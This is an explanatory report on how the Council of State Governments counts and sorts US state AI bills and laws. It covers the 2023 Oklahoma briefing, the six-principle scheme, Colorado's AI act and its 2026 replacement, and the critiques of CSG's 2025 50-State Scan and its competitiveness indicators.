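# The Council of State Governments' Tracking and Analysis of State AI Legislation

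## What is the Council of State Governments, and how does it follow AI bills?

The Council of State Governments (CSG) is a nonpartisan, nonprofit organisation that serves US state officials. Its members are the states and territories, and it works with all three branches of their governments. Since 2023, CSG has also tracked state action on artificial intelligence, counting the AI bills that legislators file and sorting the laws that result. Each of the fifty legislatures keeps its own calendar and numbers its own bills, so a lawmaker in Oklahoma who wants to know what Connecticut has tried relies on someone having read the bills from every state.

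The Council of State Governments (CSG) grew out of the American Legislators' Association, which Colorado state senator Henry Wolcott Toll founded in 1925. Toll compiled a roll of all 7,500 state legislators because nobody had one. CSG itself dates from October 1933, when Toll met the association's managers in a hotel in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, according to its magazine *CSG Capitol Ideas* (2023). The national office is now in Lexington, Kentucky, and its Center of Innovation produces most of CSG's national policy research. In the autumn of 2023, CSG had 56 member states and territories, more than 300 employees and a budget of $58 million, according to CSG South's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation in the South*.

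Four regional offices carry out much of CSG's work. CSG East, in New York City since 1937, covers the eleven states from Maine to Maryland, plus Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and five Canadian provinces, according to its *Toronto 2023 Full Agenda* (2023). CSG Midwest, in Chicago, supports a conference of eleven states and Saskatchewan, with three more provinces as affiliates, according to its *2025 Midwest Brochure* (2025). CSG South, in Atlanta, has fifteen states, and CSG West, in Sacramento, has thirteen. Because the regions run their own programmes and annual meetings, CSG's work on AI comes from several offices and does not always use the same figures.

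Every state and territory pays annual dues to the Council of State Governments. The rest of its money comes from publication sales, conference fees and corporate grants, according to Wikipedia's *Council of State Governments*. CSG South likewise gets money from state appropriations, private companies and foundations. Because the state pays, its officials do not have to join, and CSG South told its audience in Oklahoma that they were already members.

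People often confuse CSG with the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which is younger and has a narrower audience. NCSL turned fifty in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It serves lawmakers and their staffs, while CSG also serves governors, agencies and judges. NCSL's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) describes the organisation as an advocate for the states in the federal system. NCSL also keeps its own database of AI bills. Both organisations belong to the "Big Seven", a group of national organisations that represent state and local government.

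Whether CSG is also an advocate depends on what the word means. *Council of State Governments* (2006), an encyclopedia entry from the Center for the Study of Federalism, says that CSG does not lobby. CSG's magazine describes the organization's Washington office as an advocate for state governments, in regular contact with Congress and the White House, but also carries a notice that CSG takes no position on state legislation. The magazine's two statements are reasonably consistent, because CSG argues for states' interests in Washington but does not tell a state which bill to pass.

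### Introduced and enacted

A state bill is introduced when a legislator files it. It goes to a committee, which may hold a hearing, amend the text or take no action. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber votes on it. If it passes, the second chamber repeats the process (except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber), and the two chambers settle any differences in wording. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. It is enacted, meaning it becomes law, if the governor signs it or the legislature overrides a veto.

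Most AI bills do not become law. *State-Level Digital Transformation Policy Scan* (2024), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, found 894 AI bills that states and territories had introduced since 2019, of which 126, or 14%, had become law. That rate can't reliably be used to estimate the number of laws from a count of introduced bills, because legislatures differ in how freely their members file. In 2022, New Jersey introduced the most bills of any state across all subjects, while New York enacted the most, according to CSG's magazine.

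Legislative calendars also distort the counts. In 2026, 44 states entered the second year of a two-year session, according to figures from the bill-tracking firm MultiState that Longterm Wiki (2026) reproduces. Unfinished bills from 2025 carried over in 23 of those states, but sponsors in the other 21 had to refile them, so a tally across both years may count one proposal twice. A tally may also double-count proposals because lawmakers often file the same text in both chambers at once.

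CSG's own writers have made mistakes in reporting the outcomes of AI bills. In *Shaping the Future of AI*, an article for CSG West, Patel (2025) wrote that states enacted 107 of "150–160 AI bills" in 2024. That is about two in three, compared with one in seven in the Beeck Center's data, and Patel does not explain which bills the range covers. In the same month, CSG West (2025), in a recap of a committee session at its annual meeting, listed California's "No Robot Bosses Act", on human involvement in employment decisions, among the state's safeguards, along with SB 53, which requires AI companies to disclose safety testing. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53, but earlier that October he had vetoed the "No Robot Bosses Act".

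### Articles, workshops and dated surveys

CSG published its first substantial piece on AI in the first 2023 issue of *Capitol Ideas*, a few months after ChatGPT came out. "The Advent of AI" is mostly a primer. It uses email spam filters to explain how a program can learn from examples instead of following written instructions, then describes the threats that states were starting to assess. These included student plagiarism and bias, such as that of an Amazon résumé-screening tool that learned from mostly male résumés to mark women down. The article also cited a World Economic Forum forecast that AI could displace up to 85 million jobs worldwide and create as many as 97 million, with the losses falling largely on blue-collar workers.

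The article discussed only one state bill, a data privacy bill that Massachusetts senator Barry Finegold had drafted mostly with ChatGPT, partly to show off the technology and partly to argue for limits on it. A page at the back of the issue listed four states that had passed personal data laws (Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia), without connecting those laws to AI. A year later CSG published its first national survey of AI laws, "AI in the States", in the Council of State Governments' *CSG Capitol Ideas* (2024). It found 29 enacted bills in 17 states and grouped them under six principles such as transparency and accountability. The list included three of the four privacy laws, so some of the apparent growth between the two issues came from CSG counting more laws as AI laws.

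CSG's regional offices mostly hold meetings and publish reports on them. In May 2025, 25 legislators from nine Midwestern states and Saskatchewan met in Chicago for two days to discuss AI in schools, state services, consumer protection and the energy demand of data centres (CSG Midwest, 2025). CSG ran the workshop with the EPI Center, a non-advocacy programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. CSG West held a similar workshop in Sacramento with the same partner for nearly 30 western legislators. Patel's article on the Sacramento workshop includes a table of recommended actions, such as requiring disclosure of AI use, mandating audits and defining algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment that results from an AI system) in law. None of this endorses a particular bill, so it stays within CSG's rule against taking positions, though the recommendations come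 close to breaking it.

CSG's most comprehensive product is the 50-State Scan, a series of state-by-state policy reports. CSG published the third edition, which is devoted to AI, in November 2025, according to StateScoop, a news site on government technology. Government Technology (2025) reported that CSG had counted 252 AI measures proposed by states and territories that year.

All of these surveys describe legislation as of a particular date. CSG does not appear to have ever kept a continuously updated tracker where a reader can look up an AI bill's current status. Even CSG West's *Technology & Future of Work*, the region's topic page, is a list of event notices and recaps. For current information, a legislator would have to use another source, such as the state-by-state map in MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, or email CSG's research desk. A survey is still useful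 because someone has read the bills and decided what they have in common. But it starts to go out of date as soon as the next session opens, and CSG has changed both its definitions and its unit of counting from one survey to the next. The figure of 29 is for laws over several years and the figure of 252 is for proposals in a single year, so together they don't show a trend.

### The October 2023 briefing in Oklahoma

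The earliest detailed survey from any CSG office seems to be a briefing that CSG South gave to the Oklahoma Senate in October 2023. The slides list Anne Brody, the office's director of public policy and research, and Cody Allen, a senior policy analyst.

They began with the problem of defining AI, and compared several legal definitions. A federal bill, the National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020, covered any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Louisiana's Senate Concurrent Resolution 49 (2023) described AI as computer science combined with "robust datasets to enable problem-solving measures directly to consumers". Texas's HB 2060 (2023) required much more of a system, which had to perceive an environment by acquiring data, interpret what it found, and then act or imitate intelligent behaviour towards a specific goal,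 learning from how its earlier actions had affected that environment. CSG South also included a Texas bill from 2009, which defined AI as an application that "mimics human thought and cognitive processes to solve complex problems".

The Texas definition is longer than the federal one but may well cover less. For example, a program that uses a fixed formula to score benefit claims for likely fraud makes predictions for a human purpose, so the federal definition covers it. On a strict reading, the Texas definition does not, because the program doesn't adapt to the results of its earlier actions. The Louisiana definition is odder still because it ties AI to consumers, even though it appears in a resolution to study AI in the state's own operations and procurement. A count of AI bills would therefore differ depending on which of the three definitions was used.

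CSG South did not state which definition it used for its totals. It found that 49 states and territories had filed AI-related bills since 2003, and that at least 39 states proposed 227 of them in 2023 alone. Massachusetts had the most, with 72 since 2010. South Dakota filed only one, in 2020. These figures all count introduced bills, and the slides do not give the number that passed.

The briefing also ranked the states that had filed the most AI bills between 2003 and 2023. Virginia came first, Texas and Alabama tied for second, and West Virginia and Florida followed. Oklahoma, with 11 bills, shared eighth place with Mississippi and Tennessee. The ranking almost certainly covers only the South, though its heading doesn't say so. Every state in it belongs to CSG South, and it omits Massachusetts, which the same briefing puts at the top nationally. An Oklahoma senator could have read the slide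 as placing the state among the ten most active in the country.

Several Southern measures set up bodies to study AI. Arkansas created a task force on data sharing between agencies in 2019, with AI as one of the tools under consideration. Louisiana's resolution directed a joint legislative committee to report at least 60 days before the 2024 session. Texas's HB 2060 created an advisory council and ordered an inventory of the AI systems that the state was using or considering. The inventory is a modest but necessary step, because a state needs to know which systems it has before it can regulate them.

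Alabama went further by limiting how police use facial recognition. Under its SB 56 (2022), a match cannot be the only ground for an arrest or a warrant, though officers may use it with other evidence. Georgia's HB 203 (2023) allowed AI in eye assessments on conditions that included the patient's informed consent. Other measures promoted AI. Texas encouraged state and local government to use it as early as 2019, and West Virginia started a pilot programme that uses it to catalogue the condition of the state's roads.

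Some states were also spending money:

| State | Appropriation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | More than $4 million | A customer service chatbot for the Department of Health |
| Georgia | $5 million | To match a $65 million federal grant for AI in manufacturing, aimed at rural south-west Georgia |
| North Carolina | $5.2 million | An AI school safety pilot in two school districts |

CSG South also picked a few bills from outside the region for contrast. A New York bill would have stopped film companies from using AI to displace the workers who qualified them for a tax credit. Finegold's Massachusetts bill appeared again, this time as a bill to regulate AI rather than a privacy bill. According to the slides, Connecticut's SB 1103 (2023) created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, a task force and an inventory. When CSG's magazine described the enacted law a few months later, it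 mentioned agency reviews and a working group but no such office. Bills often lose provisions before they reach the governor, so the slides may have described an earlier version.

CSG South closed with five points of consensus, which it drew from the most common legislative actions in the region:

- study the issues with a variety of stakeholders
- update existing data and consumer privacy law
- ensure human oversight and review
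- raise literacy in AI and other emerging technology
- continue to set guardrails for government's own use of AI

The briefing's examples support some of these points better than others. Many of the examples are study bodies, the Texas inventory fits the last point, and Alabama's rule on arrests is a fairly clear example of human oversight. The slides cite no Southern bill on privacy or literacy, although Virginia, Tennessee and Texas had all passed privacy laws by then, and CSG's national survey would soon count all three as AI legislation. "Consensus" overstates what a handful of the fifteen states had done. On this evidence, no Southern state had yet passed a comprehensive framework, meaning a law that sets duties for AI across many sectors, and CSG South did not suggest that any should.

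## How has CSG sorted state AI laws?

In CSG's first national survey of state AI laws, in late 2023, policy analyst Rachel Wright sorted the laws by the principle each one served. The survey covered 29 laws that 17 states had enacted in the previous five years, and 12 of the laws dealt with data privacy and accountability. Wright and Souers presented the scheme to general readers in *What Does AI Policy in the States Look Like?*, a CSG feature that a Substack newsletter reprinted. They advised states to decide first which principles AI systems should meet, and then to base legislation on those principles.

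CSG's main model for sorting the laws was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in October 2022. This guidance has no legal force, so a state that wants the Blueprint's principles to bind companies has to pass a law.

### The six principles

The table pairs each principle with a law that illustrates it. The bill numbers come from *States strike out on their own on AI, privacy regulation* (Gross, 2024), a States Newsroom article that reused Wright's categories the following July. The article has no separate heading for unsafe systems or accountability, so the laws shown for those two principles are the closest fit on the list.

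| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary collaboration | Lawmakers, technologists, academics and businesses advise together on how people design and use AI | Texas HB 2060 (2023), which created an advisory council |
| Protection from unsafe or ineffective systems | People should not suffer foreseeable harm, even if unintended, from AI that is dangerous or does not work | California AB 302 (2023), which ordered an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies |
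| Data privacy | The law limits how AI systems collect and use personal data | Delaware HB 154 (2023), which lets residents see, correct and delete data that companies hold on them |
| Transparency | People should know when an AI system is in use | Illinois HB 2557 (2019), which requires an applicant's consent before an employer uses AI to analyse a video interview |
| Protection from discrimination | AI should not lead to different treatment by race, sex, religion, disability and so on | Colorado SB 21-169 (2021), which bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms and outside consumer data |
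| Accountability | Those who build or use AI must follow the rules and answer for breaches | Virginia SB 1392 (2021), a privacy law that the state's attorney general enforces |

The Blueprint has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. CSG's list keeps the first four but calls notice and explanation "transparency". It leaves out human alternatives, the idea that a person should be able to opt out of an automated system or reach a human when it fails.

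CSG's list also has two headings that the Blueprint lacks, collaboration and accountability. Wright and Souers credited legal scholars and AI technologists as well as the White House, so the extra headings may have come from those scholars and technologists. The headings suit a legislature because much of what states had done by 2023 was to set up councils and working groups, and those laws would have had no obvious place under the Blueprint's headings alone.

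CSG does not seem to have treated accountability as a separate group of laws. Gross listed 13 bills under data privacy, including one from Utah, which is not among CSG's 17 states. The other 12 match the number that Wright and Souers gave for privacy and accountability together, and are probably the same laws. CSG probably linked them to both principles because privacy laws usually name someone to enforce them. Nearly all of them are general privacy laws that apply whether or not a company uses AI, so "12 of 29" is weaker evidence of AI regulation than it appears.

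### New headings in 2024

By July 2024 the six principles no longer covered what states were passing. Gross kept four of Wright's headings (collaboration, data privacy, transparency and discrimination) and merged unsafe systems into collaboration, which was renamed "interdisciplinary collaboration and oversight". The article added headings for elections (eight laws), schools (two) and computer-generated sexual images (two). One of the school laws, Tennessee's S 1711, required schools to write an AI policy for the 2024–25 year. Iowa and South Dakota had made it a crime to create sexually explicit images of children with AI.

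Wright's principles group laws by what they are meant to protect, while the new headings, such as "elections" and "schools," group them by where people use the technology. A law that requires a label on AI-made campaign advertisements concerns both transparency and elections, so whoever compiles the list has to choose a heading.

The article's figures come from several places:

- The 29 laws are CSG's figure, from Wright's 2023 research.
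- The count of more than 300 bills introduced between January and June 2024 is from Heather Morton, an analyst at NCSL.
- The totals of 28 states and "nearly 60 laws" are the reporter's, with no source given.

The count of 28 states probably still builds on CSG's work, since Gross wrote that 11 new states had enacted AI laws in 2024, and adding those to CSG's 17 gives 28. But the article's list has only 51 bill numbers from 25 states, and it omits Washington, one of CSG's 17. The figure of "28 states and nearly 60 laws" is therefore best treated as a rough journalistic total, not as an update that CSG issued.

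### Two kinds of election deepfake law

Election laws were the largest of the new groups. CSG Midwest's *Michigan, Minnesota laws ban ‘deep fakes’ in election campaigns* (2024) described two early examples. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

Michigan mostly relies on disclosure. A package of bills from late 2023 requires political advertisements that use AI to disclose it and bars campaigns from using "materially deceptive media", such as a false depiction of a candidate meant to damage the candidate's reputation or chances. The ban does not apply if the material carries a clearly visible disclaimer that it has been manipulated and that the speech or conduct did not occur. Minnesota's HF 1370, signed in May 2023, instead made it a crime to use deepfakes to influence an election, and CSG Midwest mentioned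 no exception for labelled ones.

Suppose a campaign clones an opponent's voice and has it promise to close the local hospital. The campaign may run the clip in Michigan if it carries the disclaimer, but risks prosecution in Minnesota. Michigan's approach leaves more room for satire and other political speech, but it depends on viewers noticing the label and on nobody cropping it out before sharing the clip. A ban doesn't rely on a label, but a prosecution may well come too late to affect the vote.

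These laws also fit poorly into Wright's scheme. Michigan's could go under transparency, but a criminal ban on a kind of political message does not fit naturally under any of the six principles. HF 1370 also covers people who share fake sexual images of others, so it would fall under two of the headings Gross added. Wright and Souers named neither state among their 17, although Minnesota's law was about seven months old when CSG made its December 2023 count. Gross's election list also omits both.

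### Colorado's SB 24-205

Wright and Souers quoted Matt Perault, director of the Center on Technology Policy at the University of North Carolina, who liked the idea of using existing civil rights law against biased AI but thought that comprehensive, industry-wide rules might also be necessary. Colorado became the first state to pass such a law in May 2024, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) is 26 pages long, and most of it depends on four definitions.

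Under the act, a *consequential decision* is one that has a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

A *high-risk system* is an AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it, meaning that its output helps with the decision and could change the result. The definition excludes systems that only perform a narrow procedural task. It also excludes ordinary tools such as spreadsheets and spell-checkers, unless someone uses them to make or shape a consequential decision.

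A *developer* is anyone doing business in Colorado who builds an AI system or intentionally and substantially modifies one. A *deployer* is anyone doing business there who uses a high-risk system.

Suppose a Denver employer buys software to rank job applicants and interviews only the top twenty. The software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The system is high-risk even though a human picks the person to hire, because the ranking decides who gets an interview. If the software only put every CV into the same layout, it would probably count as performing a narrow procedural task. If the employer deliberately changed the software in a way that created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination, the employer would also become a developer.

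Both parties had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it relied on existing law to determine what counted as discrimination. It added a duty to look for that discrimination in advance.

The developer had to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, and an account of how it had tested for bias. It also had to publish a statement on its high-risk systems. If it learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer.

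The deployer's duties were heavier. It had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, and check annually that its systems were not discriminating. It also had to tell applicants about the system before the decision. A rejected applicant was entitled to:

- the main reasons for the decision, including how far the AI had contributed
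- the type of data used and where it came from
- a chance to correct wrong personal data
- an appeal, with human review if technically feasible

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme, the assessments and the public statement if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. They still had to give applicants the notices and the chance to appeal.

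Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so individuals could not sue under it. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice. A company that had followed the rules was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The act also gave a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation itself while following a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Wright and Souers had recommended the NIST framework to states as a voluntary resource, but in Colorado following it could have helped a company win a case.

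### The trouble with a single label

In the July 2024 list, Gross put Colorado's SB 24-205 under collaboration and oversight. This is hard to defend because the act sets up no council, task force or working group. The headings of both main sections refer to a "duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination", and the same article described the law's focus as reducing consumer harm and discrimination. The list includes Colorado under discrimination only for its narrower 2021 insurance law.

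CSG may have put Colorado's act under the merged heading because that heading covered foreseeable harm from unsafe systems as well as working groups, and the act refers repeatedly to foreseeable risk. But a legislator looking under the discrimination heading for a model bill would have found four laws and missed Colorado's, the most ambitious in the country.

No single label would have been right, because the act touches five of CSG's six principles. The duty of care falls under discrimination, the notices under transparency, the right to correct data under privacy, risk management under unsafe systems, and the attorney general's powers under accountability. The act hardly touches the sixth principle, collaboration. The right to human review fits none of the six, since it comes closest to the Blueprint principle that CSG left out.

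Giving each law a single label ensures that the categories add up to the total number of laws. This works well for short laws with one purpose, such as a resolution to study AI, but badly for comprehensive frameworks, and a count by category will understate any principle that mostly appears inside larger laws. Tagging each law with every principle it serves would avoid this undercount, though readers would need to know that the categories no longer add up to the number of laws.

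### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

SB 24-205 never took effect as planned. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations on 17 May 2024 and asked legislators to revisit it before its duties began in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session that year they only delayed the duties until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge went ahead, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

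The Colorado General Assembly then replaced the act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on 14 May. The duties it imposes begin on 1 January 2027. It drops the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. Unlike the earlier act, it does not cover legal services.

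| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers a system if it | is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Internal checks | Risk programme, impact assessments, annual reviews | Records kept for three years |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons and data sources, with no fixed deadline | Plain description within 30 days, more on request |
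| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Companies that fix violations | A defence, if they also follow a recognised framework | Usually 60 days to fix the problem first, until 2030 |

In a 2024 article, Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver company Thumper.ai, asked Gross whether Colorado was moving from punishing actual discrimination to punishing the risk of it. Under the new law, the state mostly no longer regulates that risk. The law still provides for appeals, which Delaware representative Krista Griffith defended in the same article when she asked how someone could appeal if an algorithm's mistake kept them from getting a mortgage.

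The narrower law also passed much more easily. The House had approved the 2024 act by 41 votes to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The House approved the replacement by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed many important safety and testing requirements.

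In CSG's terms, the focus of Colorado's law has shifted from discrimination towards transparency, though the law remains in the same part of the state's statutes. Anyone who filed the 2024 act under any heading would now have to move it and decide whether to count the replacement as a second law.

The attorney general must still finish the rules explaining the new duties by 1 January. He published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this promise would not bind later decisions. EPIC and two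 other consumer groups pressed for stronger rules in written comments, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams also testified at the hearing. The office will have few people for the job, since the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the current financial year, assuming the work needs less than half of one full-time post.

As of December 2026, neither version of Colorado's AI act is in effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* on 20 November that Colorado had never implemented the 2024 act and that its successor was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI might delay the new law too.

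## What did CSG's 2025 scan of the 50 states find?

CSG published the third edition of its 50-State Scan on 19 November 2025, two years after Wright's nationwide survey and one day after President Donald Trump called on Congress to replace state AI rules with a single federal standard. According to a CSG post, the scan examined state bills and laws meant to help the AI industry develop and innovate.

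News coverage gave a different impression. StateScoop presented the scan as an account of how governors and legislatures had tried to fill gaps left by Congress, and most of the measures that Government Technology selected from it restrict what people may do with AI. It matters which description is more accurate, because CSG also used the scan to compare how well placed states are for AI growth, partly by the number of AI bills they introduce.

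### Proposals and laws

CSG cited its total of 252 proposed measures for 2025 as a sign that AI was a top legislative priority. Neither StateScoop nor Government Technology reported how CSG searched for the measures or how much a bill had to concern AI to be counted. According to StateScoop, CSG also wrote that states had introduced "thousands" of AI bills since ChatGPT came out in 2022, which suggests a much looser count than the 252.

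Most of these proposals probably failed. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, counted a similar total of 260 measures by August 2025, of which 22 had passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found about the same success rate among 210 bills that could affect private companies, with about 9% enacted.

CSG also found that 12 states had not yet enacted any AI legislation. The other 38 had, up from 17 in the 2023 survey. This count is a better guide to the spread of AI law than the figure of 252, because each state counts once however many bills its legislators file. Some of the increase may come from a wider definition of an AI law.

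The figure is also a poor measure of how strict the laws are. In the 2023 survey, a law that set up a working group was enough to put a state on the list. Hayden (2026) found in *Patchwork or Consensus* that states enacted 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 (12%) regulate those who develop or deploy AI.

### The measures CSG cited

Government Technology's summary of the scan names eight measures. Some were laws, others were bills still before a legislature, and one was a resolution.

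CSG's example of legislation on government use of AI was Texas SB 1964 (2025), which set rules for transparent use by public bodies. Texas had ordered an inventory of its AI systems only two years earlier. On training, CSG cited Louisiana's HR 320, which encourages professional development in AI at state education agencies and institutions. A House resolution states the wishes of one chamber and is not a law, which may be why CSG wrote of "measures" rather than "bills".

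CSG credited Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act with the first consumer protections centred on AI. The governor signed it in March 2024, and it requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI to consumers, according to a CNBC article that the Massachusetts High Technology Council reposted. It is doubtful that Utah's protections were the first, because Colorado's law on insurers' algorithms dates from 2021 and people who buy insurance are consumers. CSG's claim is true only if it is limited to laws that cover consumers in general.

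The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Government Technology described it as requiring explicit consent for the commercial use of biometric data, meaning bodily measurements such as fingerprints or the geometry of a face. Texas already had a consent law for biometric identifiers, dating from 2009. The new act makes clear that a company cannot infer consent from a photograph it finds online, unless the person in it made the photograph public. The act also requires state agencies to disclose publicly how they use AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?*

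The two election measures differ in the same way as the Michigan and Minnesota laws of 2023. North Dakota's HB 1167 requires a disclaimer on political media that use AI to impersonate someone. Government Technology describes California's AB 502 as prohibiting malicious AI-generated media in election communications. That description also fits AB 2839, a 2024 California law that a federal judge blocked on free-speech grounds within weeks of its signing. A legislator who wants to copy California's approach should therefore check which parts of it the courts have left in force.

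CSG discussed the last two measures in relation to public trust, noting that only 32% of Americans trust AI. Michigan's HB 4668 would protect whistleblowers, which matters because a company's staff may be the only people who know that a system is unsafe. When competing landlords take advice from the same rent-setting software, their rents can rise together without the landlords speaking to one another. North Carolina's HB 970 would stop algorithms from pushing up rents in this way. Neither bill had become law when CSG published the scan.

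The scan also covered states' own use of AI in policing, public education and administration, and their partnerships with companies. Its examples of partnerships were Amazon's investment in AI infrastructure in Pennsylvania, New York's Empire AI initiative, and an agreement between California and the chipmaker NVIDIA to train workers. These partnerships fit CSG's description of the scan much better than the laws do, since Louisiana's resolution is the only one of the eight measures that purely promotes AI.

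### The seven competitiveness indicators

CSG compares states on seven measures, which it calls the State AI Competitiveness Indicators. Government Technology listed the measures but did not report the states' scores or how much weight CSG gave each one.

*Forbes Top 50 AI firms* is the number of companies in the state on *Forbes* magazine's annual list of promising AI businesses. The list is for privately held companies, so Google and Microsoft don't count toward their home states' scores. Many of the fifty are in California and most states have none, so the measure does little to distinguish states such as Iowa and Kansas.

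*Venture capital* is money that investors put into start-ups in return for a share of the company. It shows where investors expect growth. It overlaps with the Forbes measure because firms on that list have usually raised a lot of it.

*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) describes *data centres* as large facilities that hold the servers, storage and other equipment needed to run computers and networks. A simple count gives a small facility the same weight as a vast one and is a poor guide to employment. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026), a data centre may create up to 1,500 jobs during construction but only about 10 to 20 permanent ones. Data centres can bring in substantial local property tax, but some states give up more than $1 billion a year in incentives to attract the industry.

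*Annual net electricity generation* is the electricity a state's power plants produce in a year, minus what the plants use. Data centres used 4.4% of all US electricity in 2023, according to a Berkeley Lab estimate in the National Conference of State Legislatures' *AI in Energy*. The largest AI data centres under construction in 2025 will use as much electricity as two million households. A state's total generation does not show how much power is available for new data centres, because homes and factories may already need all of it. Electricity also crosses state lines, so a state with few power plants can still host data centres.

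*Cloud infrastructure capability* refers to computing power that customers rent over the internet. Government Technology gave no unit for it. Cloud services run in data centres, so a state that does well on one measure will probably do well on the other.

*Jobs requiring AI skills* is the percentage of a state's jobs that require such skills. Most of the other indicators, as Government Technology described them, are totals, which favour large states. A percentage allows a fair comparison between small states such as Delaware and large ones such as Texas.

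The seventh indicator is *AI legislation introduced*. It is the only one that a legislature controls directly, and the hardest to defend.

New Jersey State Policy Lab's *The State AI Readiness Index* (2025) rates how prepared a state is to use AI in its own public services, under the headings of government, workforce, data and infrastructure. CSG's seven indicators do not measure this, even though CSG's members are state governments. Like CSG, CNBC treats lawmaking as part of the competition between states. It began to consider states' AI efforts in its business rankings in 2024, and its article named regulation, innovation and talent as areas where leaders were emerging.

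### Do more bills make a state more competitive?

Government Technology described the legislation indicator in two ways that could produce very different rankings. It first described the indicator as the introduction of AI legislation "to support development", and then wrote that the number of AI-related measures counts towards a state's competitiveness.

The indicator makes some sense if CSG counted only supportive bills, because a bill to fund a shared computing centre or train technicians is at least an attempt to attract the industry. But many bills are mixed, so someone would have to decide which ones are supportive. According to IAPP's *US state AI legislation*, Texas will set up the country's second regulatory sandbox for AI, after Utah's. A sandbox lets companies test products for a limited time under relaxed rules. Both states created theirs in the same acts that CSG cited for protecting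 consumers and biometric data, so each act both supports the industry and regulates it.

If CSG counted every AI bill, North Carolina's rent bill would improve the state's score, even though it is meant to stop companies from selling a certain kind of AI service there. A bill to ban data centres would also raise a state's score, but that gain could disappear if the bill passed and the number of data centres fell.

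Businesses benefit from clear rules, which is a reason to count laws, though it is also the best argument for counting bills of every kind. A company that wants to sell software to a state agency has to know what the agency may buy and what it must disclose. A bill that is still in committee makes the rules less certain, and most bills never get any further. CSG cited experts who argued that differences between state AI laws do not hinder public-private partnerships and may even enable them. This is plausible, but it also supports counting laws. Dawson and colleagues found that New York had introduced the most AI measures in 2025, while Texas had passed the most. An indicator based on introductions puts New York first, though a company would have found more settled rules in Texas.

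The three partnerships are also weak evidence. New York and California introduce many AI bills, but they would probably attract partners whatever their legislatures did, because they have large economies, leading universities and many technology firms.

Technology Councils of North America, an industry group, draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of count. Its report *AI Is Fueling Jobs, Investment and Growth Across All 50 States* calls the states that introduced the most AI bills "legal risk hotspots": New York, Massachusetts, Texas, California, Illinois and New Jersey. The group argues that so many bills raise compliance costs and discourage investment. Of these six states, only Texas and Illinois are also among the seven it lists as leading states for new data centres.

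The group's reading is also too simple. Texas attracts data centres despite its many bills, so the bills alone cannot be much of a deterrent. And if the proposals resemble the laws that Hayden counted, most would place no duties on AI developers or deployers. A bill about deepfakes of candidates or chatbots in a state office has little effect on where a company builds a data centre.

Wealth probably explains part of the pattern. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found that richer states generate more legislation overall, and that both the number and the share of their AI bills that fail are higher. They also found that states with highly educated populations tend to introduce more ambitious and technically demanding bills, which divide the interested parties. Rich, well-educated states are also likely to have more venture capital and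 more jobs that need AI skills. A state may therefore have many AI bills and a strong AI industry even if the bills did nothing to create the industry. Adding the bill count to the other six indicators partly rewards rich states twice for their wealth.

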